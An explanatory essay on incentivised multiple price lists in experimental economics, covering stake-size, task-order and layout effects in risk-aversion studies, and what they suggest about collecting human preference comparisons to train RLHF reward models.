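# Order and stake-size effects in incentivised price lists, and what they imply for collecting human preferences to train reward models

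## What does a price list have in common with a preference comparison?

A multiple price list is an ordered table in which each row offers a choice between two options. One feature of the options changes from row to row, and the row where a person switches from one option to the other reveals a preference. Experimental economists use these lists to measure things they cannot observe directly, especially attitudes to risk. The choices usually involve real money. A choice is incentivised if it can determine what the person receives, and hypothetical if it cannot.

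Companies that build language models collect similar data. They show a paid worker, called an annotator, two or more answers from a model and ask which is better. Each judgement is a preference comparison. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any answer, and they use the scores to train the language model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

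Economists have done a good deal of work measuring how much answers on a price list can shift with things that should be irrelevant, such as the previous task or the other rows on the page. Much of what they learned could apply to preference comparisons, provided the two instruments work alike. The arithmetic behind them is nearly identical, but the person has to make a quite different judgment in each.

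### The ten-row list

The standard example of a price list is the table that *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) used with 212 people, mostly students, to test whether larger stakes make people more cautious.

| Row | Option A (safe) | Option B (risky) | Average payoff, A minus B | r if this is the last safe choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% chance of $2.00, 90% of $1.60 | 10% chance of $3.85, 90% of $0.10 | $1.17 | below −0.95 |
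| 2 | 20% of $2.00, 80% of $1.60 | 20% of $3.85, 80% of $0.10 | $0.83 | −0.95 to −0.49 |
| 3 | 30% of $2.00, 70% of $1.60 | 30% of $3.85, 70% of $0.10 | $0.50 | −0.49 to −0.15 |
| 4 | 40% of $2.00, 60% of $1.60 | 40% of $3.85, 60% of $0.10 | $0.16 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| 5 | 50% of $2.00, 50% of $1.60 | 50% of $3.85, 50% of $0.10 | −$0.18 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| 6 | 60% of $2.00, 40% of $1.60 | 60% of $3.85, 40% of $0.10 | −$0.51 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
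| 7 | 70% of $2.00, 30% of $1.60 | 70% of $3.85, 30% of $0.10 | −$0.85 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 8 | 80% of $2.00, 20% of $1.60 | 80% of $3.85, 20% of $0.10 | −$1.18 | 0.97 to 1.37 |
| 9 | 90% of $2.00, 10% of $1.60 | 90% of $3.85, 10% of $0.10 | −$1.52 | above 1.37 |
| 10 | $2.00 for certain | $3.85 for certain | −$1.85 | no value fits |

Participants saw only the two options, not the last two columns, and a ten-sided die settled each gamble. In row 1, the risky option, B, has a one-in-ten chance of its big prize, and almost everyone takes A. B improves further down the list, until in row 10 the choice is between a certain $2.00 from A and a certain $3.85 from B. The row where a person switches from A to B is their switching point. Someone who cares only about the average payoff takes A in the first four rows and B in the last six, because A's average is 16 cents higher in row 4 and B's is 18 cents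 higher in row 5.

To turn the switching point into a number, economists assume a utility function, a formula for how much an amount of money is worth to the person. Holt and Laury worked with this one:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

Here x is the amount in dollars and r is relative risk aversion, where 0 means risk-neutral and higher values mean more cautious. (At r = 1, the natural logarithm of x replaces the formula.) With r = 0.5, the formula becomes twice the square root of x, so $4 is worth only twice as much as $1. Each extra dollar adds less value than the last, which makes a gamble with one big prize less appealing.

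Now take a person who makes six safe choices and then switches. She preferred A in row 6 and B in row 7, which gives two inequalities:

Row 6: 0.6·u(2.00) + 0.4·u(1.60) > 0.6·u(3.85) + 0.4·u(0.10)

Row 7: 0.7·u(2.00) + 0.3·u(1.60) < 0.7·u(3.85) + 0.3·u(0.10)

Neither has a neat algebraic solution, but trying out values of r is enough. At r = 0.41, both sides of the row 6 line come to about 2.43, so anyone less cautious would have switched to B by that row. At r = 0.68, both sides of the row 7 line come to about 3.82, so anyone more cautious would have chosen A in that row too. Her r therefore lies between 0.41 and 0.68. At r = 0.5, for example, A has the higher value in row 6, by 2.71 to 2.61, and B has the higher value in row 7, by 2.94 to 2.74.

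The inference depends heavily on the formula. Multiplying every prize by 20 multiplies both sides of the comparison in each row by 20^(1−r). This factor cancels, so a person with a constant r should switch at the same row whether the safe prize is $2 or $40. That prediction made the table useful for studying stake size.

People also make mistakes. In the first low-stakes round, 28 of the 212 participants went back to A after choosing B, which no value of r can explain. Holt and Laury counted the safe choices. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, instead gave these participants a wider interval for r, which seems more honest.

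### Why only one row pays

After a participant had filled in the sheet, Holt and Laury picked just one of the ten rows at random, played out the gamble the participant had chosen there, and paid the result.

If every row paid, a person's choice in one row could depend on her choices in the others. In an example from Ohio State University, someone makes several choices between a safe treasury bill and a risky stock. She may dislike risk and still pick the stock every time, because a portfolio of several stocks can be fairly low-risk. An economist who looked at each choice separately would wrongly conclude that she likes risk.

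Drawing a single row removes that motive. Suppose a participant prefers A in row 6 but considers ticking B. If the draw lands on any of the other nine rows, her choice in row 6 doesn't affect what she receives. If it lands on row 6, ticking A gives her the option she prefers, so ticking B can only leave her worse off.

This argument assumes only monotonicity, which means that people never choose a dominated gamble, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. *Incentives in Experiments*, by Healy, Azrieli and Chambers, proves that under this assumption alone, paying for one randomly chosen problem is essentially the only scheme that makes it optimal to answer truthfully.

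Economists hope for isolation, where people answer each row as they would if it were the only question. This assumption can fail, because a person might treat the whole sheet as one large gamble. A "certain" $1 in some row is then not certain, since a different row may be drawn for payment, and somebody who puts a special value on certainty loses that reason to choose it.

Freeman and Mayraz (2018), in *Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking*, tested isolation with 1,560 people recruited online. The key question was a choice between $1.00 for certain and an 85% chance of $1.40. When it was the only question, 23% took the gamble. When it was one of seven in a list and a random draw decided which row paid, 41% did. In another group, who saw the same list but knew in advance that only the 85% question would pay, 35% did. Showing the other rows therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the 18-point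 increase, and random payment can account for at most the rest.

Freeman and Mayraz suspect that the list may even be the better measure of people's preferences. They conjecture that people are unsure of their own preferences, choose cautiously while they are unsure, and find out what they want by working through related choices. Nearly a quarter of the people who knew which row would determine their payment went straight to it, and they were about as cautious as those who never saw a list, which fits the conjecture rather well.

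Other tests suggest that the payment scheme is more to blame. Brown and Healy (2018), in *Separated decisions*, found that random payment changed answers when all the rows appeared in a single list, but not when they shuffled the rows and put each on its own screen. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, reports that in that experiment random payment made people switch later, while seeing the whole list made them switch earlier (though this second shift fell just short of statistical significance). The two effects nearly cancelled, so an ordinary list could seem unbiased by chance. With only about 60 people per group, none of these shifts is estimated very precisely.

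Separate screens don't guarantee undistorted answers either. Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *Validated RIS*, showed 1,003 people one question at a time, and random payment still distorted two of the four decisions they checked. It also obscured the relationship between answers. For one pair of related gambles, 59% of people appeared to choose consistently in the uncorrected data, compared with 69% in an estimate that corrected for the payment scheme. Random payment is still the sensible default, because paying for every answer has a known flaw and asking one question per person is very expensive. But the proof that supports random payment assumes that people respect monotonicity, which real participants only partly do.

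### From two texts to a score

A preference comparison starts from a prompt, the text that a user types in. In an example from Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, the prompt asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each write one. An annotator would read both poems and pick the better one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual training record contains only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. It leaves out which poem was on the left and what the annotator had read just before.

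A preference comparison often also leaves out the strength of the preference. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interfaces with five-point scales, which allow a tie, and eight-point scales, which do not. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to which response was better before training.

The next step is to turn choices into scores. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. If s_A and s_B are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

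P(A preferred to B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

The reward model has to learn the scores from the recorded comparisons. It is typically a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. For each comparison, training applies a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the preferred poem leads by one point, the penalty is 0.31, and if it trails by one point, the penalty is 1.31. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression on score differences.

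Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every goldfish poem changes none of them. Since each comparison stays within one prompt, the data cannot show whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good summary of a contract. A reward score has no natural zero until somebody picks one, whereas zero relative risk aversion describes a person who cares only about the average payoff.

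*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the approach using simulated robots and Atari games, not text. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to say which was better. If they called the clips equally good, the label counted half for each. If they said they could not compare them, the researchers dropped the pair. The researchers assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

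Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a general-purpose language model, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The researchers then used the fitted scores as the reward in a further round of training, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

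By 2025 and 2026, developers were using other kinds of comparisons as well as human ones. A second model can do the comparing, which developers call AI feedback. In mathematics, a program can check the result, so developers can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one without anyone having to judge them. Lambert still counts human comparisons as a central ingredient, particularly where quality can't be checked automatically, but writes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. He also notes that no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. The largest recent public sets are in the HelpSteer series from the chip company NVIDIA. The lack of open, documented data makes it hard to look for order effects in the comparisons behind leading models.

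### The same inference about different things

Both instruments take repeated choices between two options and infer a hidden quantity from them, r in one case and a score in the other. They even share a choice rule. Holt and Laury knew that people do not switch with perfect precision, so when they fitted their data they borrowed a formula from Duncan Luce, in which U_A and U_B are the expected utilities of the two options and μ measures noise:

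P(A) = U_A^(1/μ) / (U_A^(1/μ) + U_B^(1/μ))

If the score is the logarithm of U, divided by μ, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Christiano and colleagues describe their model as a special case of a rule due to Luce and Roger Shepard.

Price lists and preference comparisons also both produce correlated responses. Harrison and colleagues warn that ten choices on one price list are not ten independent observations, because a person who has switched to option B will mostly stay there. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from one ranking were so strongly correlated that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the pairs together, and they had to process each ranking as a unit.

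Both formulas also rest on the assumption that the procedure does not matter. The formula for r has no term for the rows above, and the Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the side of the screen or the previous item. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain that RLHF assumes each annotator has a preference about the answers and that the task captures it. They think both assumptions are reasonable where one answer is clearly better, but less so for questions of value, where people may form an opinion on the spot. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors' preferences depended partly on the instructions and on the setting of a paid job, and they called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect the data.

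The main difference between the instruments is whose interests are at stake. A person filling in a price list chooses for herself, with her own money, and r is a fact about her. If her neighbour has a different r, neither is wrong. An annotator judges the quality of a text meant for someone else. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to infer what whoever wrote each prompt wanted, and acknowledged that the contractors could guess wrong. The score is supposed to describe the answer, so the annotators are roughly measuring devices. When two of them disagree, one may have made a mistake, they may have different tastes, or one may take "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive.

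The case for random payment does not carry over to preference comparisons. On a price list, answering truthfully is the participant's best strategy because she may receive the option she ticked if that row is drawn. An annotator comparing two poems about a goldfish gains nothing that matters to her from receiving the one she chose. She is paid for doing the job, so careful answers must come from other measures, such as screening, training and supervision.

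An annotator's consistency is also harder to check. On a price list, a person who takes $2.00 over $3.85 in row 10, or who switches back to A after choosing B, has plainly made a mistake. Pairs of poems have no such order, so an annotator's inconsistency doesn't show unless she judges the same pair again. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were labelled by only one contractor each, for reasons of cost.

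Developers could bring the two situations closer together by having annotators judge answers to their own prompts. The annotators would then at least know what they had wanted. Lambert lists this among the open questions and credits the researcher John Schulman with the idea behind it. The worry is that annotators will reward a model for flattering them.

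## Did larger stakes or task order make people more cautious?

If a person's r is constant, larger prizes should not change her switching point. When Holt and Laury tested this in 2002, people switched later as the prizes grew, so larger stakes seemed to make them more cautious. But everyone who faced large real prizes had already filled in the same list for small ones. Harrison and colleagues objected that some of the extra caution might be a task-order effect, a change in an answer caused by earlier tasks. Both sides ran new experiments, and by 2005 they agreed that stake size affects caution but still disagreed about how much task order does.

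### Caution at 20, 50 and 90 times the money

Most participants in 2002 filled in four lists. The first was the ten-row list described above, the 1× task. The second had the same ten choices with hypothetical prizes 20 times as large. The third offered the 20× prizes for real, so the safe option paid $40 or $32 and the risky one paid $77 or $2. The fourth repeated the 1× list for real money. Some sessions left out one of the two high-stakes lists. Two small groups, of 19 and 18 people, faced 50× and 90× prizes instead of 20×, and people in the 90× sessions earned about $225 on average.

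Money that people have just won can change how they gamble. Holt and Laury therefore let participants try the real high-stakes list only if they gave up their winnings from the first list, and everyone agreed.

The average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 at 1× to 6.0 at 20×, 6.8 at 50× and 7.2 at 90×. Around the middle of the list, one more safe choice adds roughly 0.27 to r. Of the 150 people who did the real 20× list, 84 made more safe choices than they had at 1×, and only 20 made fewer. At 90×, six of the 18 people took the safe option in row 9. The risky option was worth $136 more on average, but they turned it down to avoid a one-in-ten chance of getting only $9.

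Larger hypothetical prizes did not make people more cautious. The average number of safe choices was 4.9 at 20×, 5.1 at 50× and 5.3 at 90×, all close to the 1× figure. The contrast with real prizes was striking in 2002, but later studies of payment have complicated it.

Holt and Laury concluded that a constant r could not describe these people. They fitted a more flexible utility function, in which caution grows with the size of the prize x in dollars:

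relative risk aversion at x = 0.269 + 0.0212 · x^0.731

This gives 0.30 at $2, 0.58 at $40 and 1.21 at $180. The formula has no term for whether somebody has filled in a list before. If task order made people more cautious, the formula would include that in the effect of the money, and the curve would be too steep.

### Why repeating the small-stakes list does not settle it

When the number of safe choices rose from 5.2 to 6.0, the prizes were 20 times as large, but the participants also had experience of the task. No analysis of the 2002 data can fully separate the two effects, because nobody did the real 20× list first. Experience could matter because people may understand the list better the second time, or because $40 may look bigger to someone who has just been choosing between prizes of about $2.

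Holt and Laury included the final 1× list partly to check for order effects. In the 20× sessions, people made an average of 5.2 safe choices on the first 1× list and 5.3 on the last. In the 50× and 90× sessions, the average rose from 5.3 to 5.5. Almost half of those who had faced real high stakes made the same number of safe choices on both 1× lists. If practice alone made people cautious, you would expect a bigger change.

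Harrison and colleagues gave two reasons for doubting this check. First, people may repeat their earlier answers because they want to be consistent or feel that they should be. Second, most of them had just won a good deal of money before the final list, and this time they kept it, so a wealth effect could be hiding an order effect. The second reason looks weaker, because the amount people had won made no measurable difference to their final answers. Among those who had won the $77 prize, 21 made as many safe choices as at the start, 11 made more and 14 made fewer.

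A more basic problem is that the final list measures how people behave at 1× after 20×, but the dispute is about how they behave at 20× after 1×. If small prizes make the large ones that follow feel larger, people would become more cautious at 20× and could go back to normal at 1×, which is what happened.

Holt and Laury have a better defence in the hypothetical list. It also came after the 1× list, but people made slightly fewer safe choices on it than on the 1× list. So filling in a second list does not seem to make people more cautious by itself. An order effect is still possible, but only if it depends on the money being real.

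People were more cautious at 50× than at 20×, even though both groups had done small stakes first. This is another possible defence of the stake-size explanation. Harrison and colleagues replied that it works only if the order effect is the same size at every stake. If the order effect grows with the prizes, it also explains some of the difference between 20× and 50×.

### Splitting the increase into scale and order

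There was no group who started with the large prizes. Harrison and colleagues recruited 178 people at the University of South Carolina in late 2002. Of these, 123 did the 1× list, agreed to give up their earnings from it, and then did a 10× list. The other 55 did only the 10× list. All the choices were for real money, with a top prize of $38.50. Both groups faced the same 10× prizes, so if the groups were otherwise alike, any difference in their 10× choices should come from doing the 1× list first.

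They estimated the average r in each situation:

- 1×, as the first list: 0.37
- 10×, as the only list: 0.57
- 10×, after the 1× list: 0.74

A researcher using the 2002 design would see only the 0.37 and the 0.74, and would conclude that larger stakes had doubled r. The figure in between makes it possible to split the increase:

Apparent effect of stakes: 0.74 − 0.37 = 0.37

Effect of scale: 0.57 − 0.37 = 0.20

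Effect of order: 0.74 − 0.57 = 0.17

Scale therefore accounts for 54% of the apparent effect, and order for the other 46%. Both parts were significant at the 5% level. Some people switched back and forth between the columns (16% at 1× and 10% at 10×), but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

The split between scale and order depends somewhat on the measure. In the same experiment, people made an average of 5.3 safe choices at 1× stakes, 6.0 at 10× alone and 6.4 at 10× after 1×. By this measure, scale added 0.7 safe choices and order added 0.4, so order, which should be irrelevant, still accounted for a little over a third of the increase.

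Nobody knows whether the 55 people who did only the 10× list would have been as cautious on a 1× list as the other 123 were. Harrison and colleagues adjusted for demographic differences when they tested for an order effect, but people of the same age and background can still differ a good deal in how cautious they are. No group did the lists in the opposite order, so the 0.17 applies only to going from small stakes to large ones.

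### One list per person

Holt and Laury published a reply in 2005, with new data from 216 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. One group of 48 did a real 1× list followed by a real 20× list. Everyone else did a single list. At each stake, 48 of them did a real list and 36 did a hypothetical one.

The table gives the average number of safe choices in all three experiments.

| Experiment | Payment | Lists | 1× | 10× | 20× | 50× | 90× |
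|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holt and Laury, 2002 | Real | Several | 5.2 | – | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Holt and Laury, 2002 | Hypothetical | Several | – | – | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Harrison and colleagues | Real | 1× then 10× | 5.3 | 6.4 | – | – | – |
| Harrison and colleagues | Real | One | – | 6.0 | – | – | – |
| Holt and Laury, 2005 | Real | 1× then 20× | 6.1 | – | 7.1 | – | – |
| Holt and Laury, 2005 | Real | One | 5.7 | – | 6.7 | – | – |
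| Holt and Laury, 2005 | Hypothetical | One | 5.6 | – | 5.7 | – | – |

Among people who did one list for real money, those with the 20× prizes made 6.7 safe choices on average and those with the 1× prizes made 5.7. A difference this large would occur by chance at most about 1% of the time. With hypothetical prizes, the averages were nearly the same, at 5.7 and 5.6. The paid groups had not done an earlier list, so task order cannot explain the difference between them. Larger real stakes almost certainly make people more cautious on this task.

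The evidence on order is much less clear. At 20×, people who had already done the 1× list made 7.1 safe choices on average, compared with 6.7 for those who had not. Holt and Laury ran two tests of whether the people who had done the 1× list first were more cautious. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, gave a p-value of 0.18, and a Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks, gave 0.09. If order had no effect, the tests would still find a difference at least this large 18% and 9% of the time, respectively.

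Even this gap of about 0.4 safe choices at 20× may have nothing to do with order. At 1×, the people who went on to a second list made 6.1 safe choices, compared with 5.7 for those who did only that list. Both groups were doing their first list, so order can't be the reason for that difference. The people who did two lists may simply have been a little more cautious to begin with, which would also produce the gap at 20×. Safe choices rose by exactly 1.0 from 1× to 20× with or without an earlier list, so these averages show no additional effect of order.

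But the experiment was too small to rule out an order effect. In the 2002 data, the number of safe choices at 20× had a standard deviation of about 1.6. With that much variation, two groups of 48 will often differ by 0.3 safe choices by chance. If doing the 1× list first really added 0.4 safe choices, as in South Carolina, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about one time in three. The raw gap in South Carolina isn't strong evidence either, since by the same calculation it is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

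The 2005 data also allowed a check for a slot effect, a tendency to pick an option because of its position on the screen. Holt and Laury put the safe option on the left in some sessions and on the right in others. They report that this made no difference, but give no figures. With only 24 people per side at each real stake, they could have missed a small effect. Position could matter only in the few rows of a price list where the options seem about equally good, because somebody with a slight preference for the left will still take a certain $3.85 over a certain $2.00.

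By the end of the exchange, Harrison and colleagues accepted that people become more cautious as real stakes rise, and disputed only how much. Holt and Laury accepted that an earlier list at different stakes may bias the measurement, but thought its effect at 20× was unclear. If the effect of scale is as small as it appears in the South Carolina data, a constant r may be a reasonable approximation over a narrow range of prizes. Harrison and colleagues thought auction researchers could often keep using a constant r.

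### Carry-over in other experiments

Other experiments also suggest that earlier tasks can change later answers, but they don't always make people more cautious. *Understanding the order effect in eliciting risk aversion* (Sohn, 2019) used a nationally representative Indonesian survey that asked 13,669 men and 15,590 women two sets of questions about risk in random order. Both men and women were more willing to take risks in the second set, whichever set that was, which is the opposite of what happened in South Carolina. Sohn's explanation is that familiarity gives people an illusion of control and makes them more confident. The sample is far larger than any in the original dispute, but the task was different, so the study doesn't show that the South Carolina result was wrong.

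Earlier tasks can also affect individuals without changing the average much. At Erasmus University Rotterdam, 88 economics students played a laboratory version of the television game *Deal or No Deal* ten times. Each game began with 26 closed cases containing prizes from one cent to €500. In each round, the player opened some cases, then either accepted a cash offer from the bank or carried on. A random draw at the end determined which game would pay.

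These students accepted the bank's offer in round 7.4 on average. Another 97 students, who played just once and for certain payment, accepted in round 7.8, and chance could explain the difference. But good luck in one game made students bolder in the next. They stopped in round 7.6 after a game that had gone well and in round 7.2 after one that had gone badly. A statistical analysis that accounted for the offers found a clear influence from the last two games and little or none from earlier ones. The researchers suggest that players compared the prizes with those in recent games, or became too confident after a lucky one. Players were not bolder because they felt richer, since all ten games were equally likely to pay.

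Something similar could have happened in 2002, because Holt and Laury settled each list before the next one began. It probably didn't distort their averages much, since some people were lucky and others weren't. It would matter more to a researcher describing individuals from their answers. For simple choices like those on a price list, researchers can avoid the problem by withholding all results until the end.

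People who make one choice can differ from people who make several for reasons other than order. In *Paradoxes and Mechanisms for Choice under Risk*, Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt offered people $6 for certain or an 80% chance of $10. When this was the only choice people made, 16% took the $6. When it was one of five choices in random order, and a draw decided which one paid, 45% to 50% took the $6.

Much of that large difference can't be an order effect, because participants who saw each pair of gambles only when they reached it were already more cautious than the single-choice group on their first choice. The payment scheme, or knowing that more choices were coming, seems to have been enough to make them more cautious. Participants who saw all five pairs in advance were not clearly more cautious than the single-choice group on their first choice, but they were by their fifth, which looks more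 like carry-over from earlier choices. Random payment can't explain the order effect in the dispute between Harrison and Holt, because each list paid for one random row whether or not another list came before it.

A more recent test found that a chance of real payment removed some order effects but not all. Kopsacheilis and Goerg (2023), in *Order Effects in Eliciting Preferences*, ran three studies with a total of 3,000 people. Participants filled in price lists about risk and patience, decided how much to give to charity, and rated themselves on all three traits. Half did the ratings first. When payment was hypothetical, doing the ratings first made people appear more patient and more generous. When there was a chance of real payment, it did not change average answers on the price lists, but it still increased the amount people gave to charity.

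For risk, people's self-ratings matched their price-list choices more closely when they did the price list first. This fits the suspicion of Harrison and colleagues that people try to be consistent, although Kopsacheilis and Goerg think the closer match is partly because a price list makes people think about risk in financial terms. Rating yourself is also very different from filling in the same list for a tenth of the money, so real payment may protect against the influence of an earlier self-rating but not against that of an earlier list. In South Carolina, the order effect appeared even though everyone was choosing for real money.

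Order effects are therefore hard to correct afterwards. The South Carolina estimate of 0.17 is for students who did a 1× list just before a 10× one. Subtracting it from r in the Indonesian survey, where earlier questions made people bolder, would make the error worse.

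## Does the layout of a list change the answers?

The dispute about stakes involved lists with the same ten rows in the same order. Other economists have kept the prizes fixed and removed rows from the list, reversed its order, shuffled it or shown one row at a time. None of these changes affects what any row offers. If people answer differently, that is a framing effect, a change in an answer caused by wording or layout alone.

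Economists suspect that layout affects answers through three mechanisms. Someone who is unsure where to switch may do so near the middle of the list because that seems sensible. She may anchor on the first row, so that the option she picks there appeals to her more in later rows. Or she may avoid changing her answer because she wants to look consistent. Reversing the list should change the effect of anchoring but not the pull to the middle, which should depend on which rows the list contains. A wish to look consistent is hard to tell apart from anchoring, because both would keep people on the option they started with.

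### Removing rows

On a ten-row list, the middle falls between rows 5 and 6. A cautious person who prefers to switch after row 7 might switch closer to the middle and seem bolder than she is. Researchers can test for this by dropping rows from one end, which moves the middle.

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006), in *Elicitation using multiple price list formats*, tested different formats in Denmark. They found framing effects, but concluded that a suitable experimental design can control for them. Measured attitudes to risk changed with the procedure, the participants and the format of the table, although people were generally risk averse. Discount rates, which describe how much less people value money that comes later, seemed less sensitive. In *Valuation using multiple price list formats* (2007), the same economists found that people's valuations of products were robust to possible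 framing effects, perhaps because shoppers already have a rough idea of what things cost.

Andersen and colleagues expected little pull to the middle in Holt and Laury's list, because its probabilities can only run from 0 to 1. In *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre compared the full ten-row list with versions cut to seven rows. About 145 students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona filled in several versions, in varying order, with Holt and Laury's prizes tripled and paid in euros. The table shows the percentage who chose the safe option in two rows common to every version, with the list in its normal order and upside down.

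| Rows on the list | Row 6 | Row 7 | Row 6, reversed | Row 7, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 71% | 34% | 67% | 31% |
| 4 to 10 | 76% | 36% | 72% | 36% |
| 3 to 9 | 69% | 30% | 67% | 34% |
| 2 to 8 | 63% | 19% | 58% | 23% |
| 1 to 7 | 58% | 18% | 49% | 16% |

Removing the last three rows nearly halved the safe choices in row 7. Over the seven remaining rows, people made about 0.4 fewer safe choices on average, which is as large as the order effect in South Carolina. Removing the first three rows made little difference.

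In an earlier version of the work, *Risk aversion and embedding bias* (2006), Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre suggested that people feel they ought to switch before the list ends. They have good reason to on the full list, because row 10 offers more money for certain, but not on a list that stops at row 7. Of the 97 students in that version, 53% became less cautious when the last three rows were missing, and 13% became more cautious.

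The reversed lists count against this explanation, because removing the same rows had the same effect there, even though they would have come at the start. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre now think the quality of the rows may matter more than their position. The three removed rows have the best odds, and the economist Mark Machina had proposed a theory in which people become more cautious when their prospects are better.

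They also reject the idea that people are pulled towards switching in the middle of the list. In the seven-row lists, the share of people choosing the safe option in the middle row ranged from 36% to 97%, depending on the version. This shows that people don't simply switch in the middle, but it doesn't rule out a weaker pull. People switched earlier when the last three rows were removed, which moves the middle up the list. They switched very slightly later when the first three were removed, which moves it down, though that difference could be chance. Reversing a list leaves its middle in the same place, so the reversed lists can't show whether there is a pull.

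The effect may also be specific to this kind of list. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre gave 104 other students a list that paired the same gamble in every row, a coin toss for €15 or €5, with a guaranteed amount that rose from €5 to €15. Removing rows made no significant difference. In the fifth row, 73% took the guaranteed €9.45 on the full list and 72% did so without the last three rows. With about 83 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest shift. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre say they don't know why the two kinds of list gave different results.

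### One row at a time, upwards, downwards or shuffled

Lévy-Garboua, Maafi and colleagues (2011), in *Risk aversion and framing effects*, kept all ten rows and varied how people saw them. They recruited 240 people at universities in Paris and Rennes. Some saw the whole list at once and others saw one row at a time. The chance of the big prize rose, fell or jumped around from row to row. Each person did three or four versions, and a separate part of the design multiplied the prizes by ten.

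The researchers called a list inconsistent if the person went back to an option after leaving it, or took the certain €2.00 over the certain €3.85. With the ordinary prizes, 25% of the rising lists, 22% of the shuffled lists and 14% of the falling lists were inconsistent. Practice mattered more than order, with the rate falling from 31% on a person's first list to 18% on the second and 12% on the third. Showing rows separately raised the rate only from 19% to 21% at these prizes, although the gap was wider with the larger ones.

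Lévy-Garboua and colleagues think a falling list produces fewer mistakes because it opens with an easy question. Anyone who likes money takes €3.85 over €2.00, which gives them a clear starting point for the later questions. A rising list opens with a gamble at 10%, which gives them a less clear one. Among lists that began with the expected answer, 18% of the rising ones later became inconsistent, compared with 11% of the falling ones. A clear starting point can therefore make answers more consistent, though it may also affect them in other ways.

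The layout also affected measured caution. Showing one row at a time raised r by about 0.08, from roughly 0.49. Shuffled and falling lists each raised it by about 0.06. These effects are small, and the estimate for showing one row at a time is only about 1.7 times its standard error. Among people who made no inconsistent choices, the effect of a falling list was no longer statistically significant.

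Part of that last effect may come from how economists count safe choices. Suppose a risk-neutral person should make four of them. On a rising list, she is unsure and takes the gamble too early, in row 3. She returns to the safe option in row 4 and gambles in every row after that. She has made three safe choices instead of four, so she looks bolder than she is. If a rising list produces more of these mistakes, a falling list will seem to make people more cautious even if nobody's preferences have changed.

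The effect of separate rows has better support from other research. *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, by Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, found, as Freeman and Mayraz did, that online workers chose the risky option significantly more often within a list than in a single question. It attributed the difference to random payment, whereas Freeman and Mayraz attributed it mostly to the list itself.

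Bruner (2009), in *Changing the Probability versus Changing the Reward*, compared rising and shuffled row orders at the University of Calgary. Each row offered a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble. On one list, the prize was always $10 and its probability ran from 10% to 100%. On the other, the probability was always 50% and the prize ran from $2 to $20. Everybody did both lists, with the rows either in rising order or in one particular random order. According to Bruner, Andersen and colleagues had advised against shuffling because it makes the task harder and the answers noisier. Dropping rows also has a drawback, because it changes the range of r that the list can measure.

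Shuffling didn't produce more mistakes in this experiment. On the two rising lists, 3% and 9% of people switched more than once, compared with 0% and 8% on the shuffled lists. Bruner calls this strange, but it may be due to chance, since only about 106 people saw the rising order and 51 saw the shuffled one.

Bruner found no significant difference between the row orders after fitting a model that allowed for mistakes and for which list came first. A difference appeared only without that model, when people responded more to a higher probability than to a higher prize with the same average payoff if the rows were in rising order, but not if the order was random. Most people were slightly risk averse, so a pull to the middle should have made them look less risk averse on the rising lists, but the fitted r did not differ significantly between the two orders. This is mild evidence against the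 pull, because the group was small and saw only one of the many possible random orders.

### Switching repeatedly, or never

Economists treat two patterns as signs that people are making mistakes. The more obvious one is multiple switching, when a person returns to an option she has already switched away from. *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation* (Jack, McDermott and Sautmann, 2022) gives an example from a list about home energy reports. Suppose a customer chooses $5 over a report plus $10, then in the next row chooses the report plus $10 over $9. Together, these choices imply that she prefers $5 to $9.

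Filippin and Crosetto surveyed 54 published risk studies and found inconsistent choices in 17.1% of observations. People who are weak at maths make them much more often. But Bruner points out that someone who switches more than once may be indifferent between the options rather than mistaken, because his lists gave people no way to say they were indifferent.

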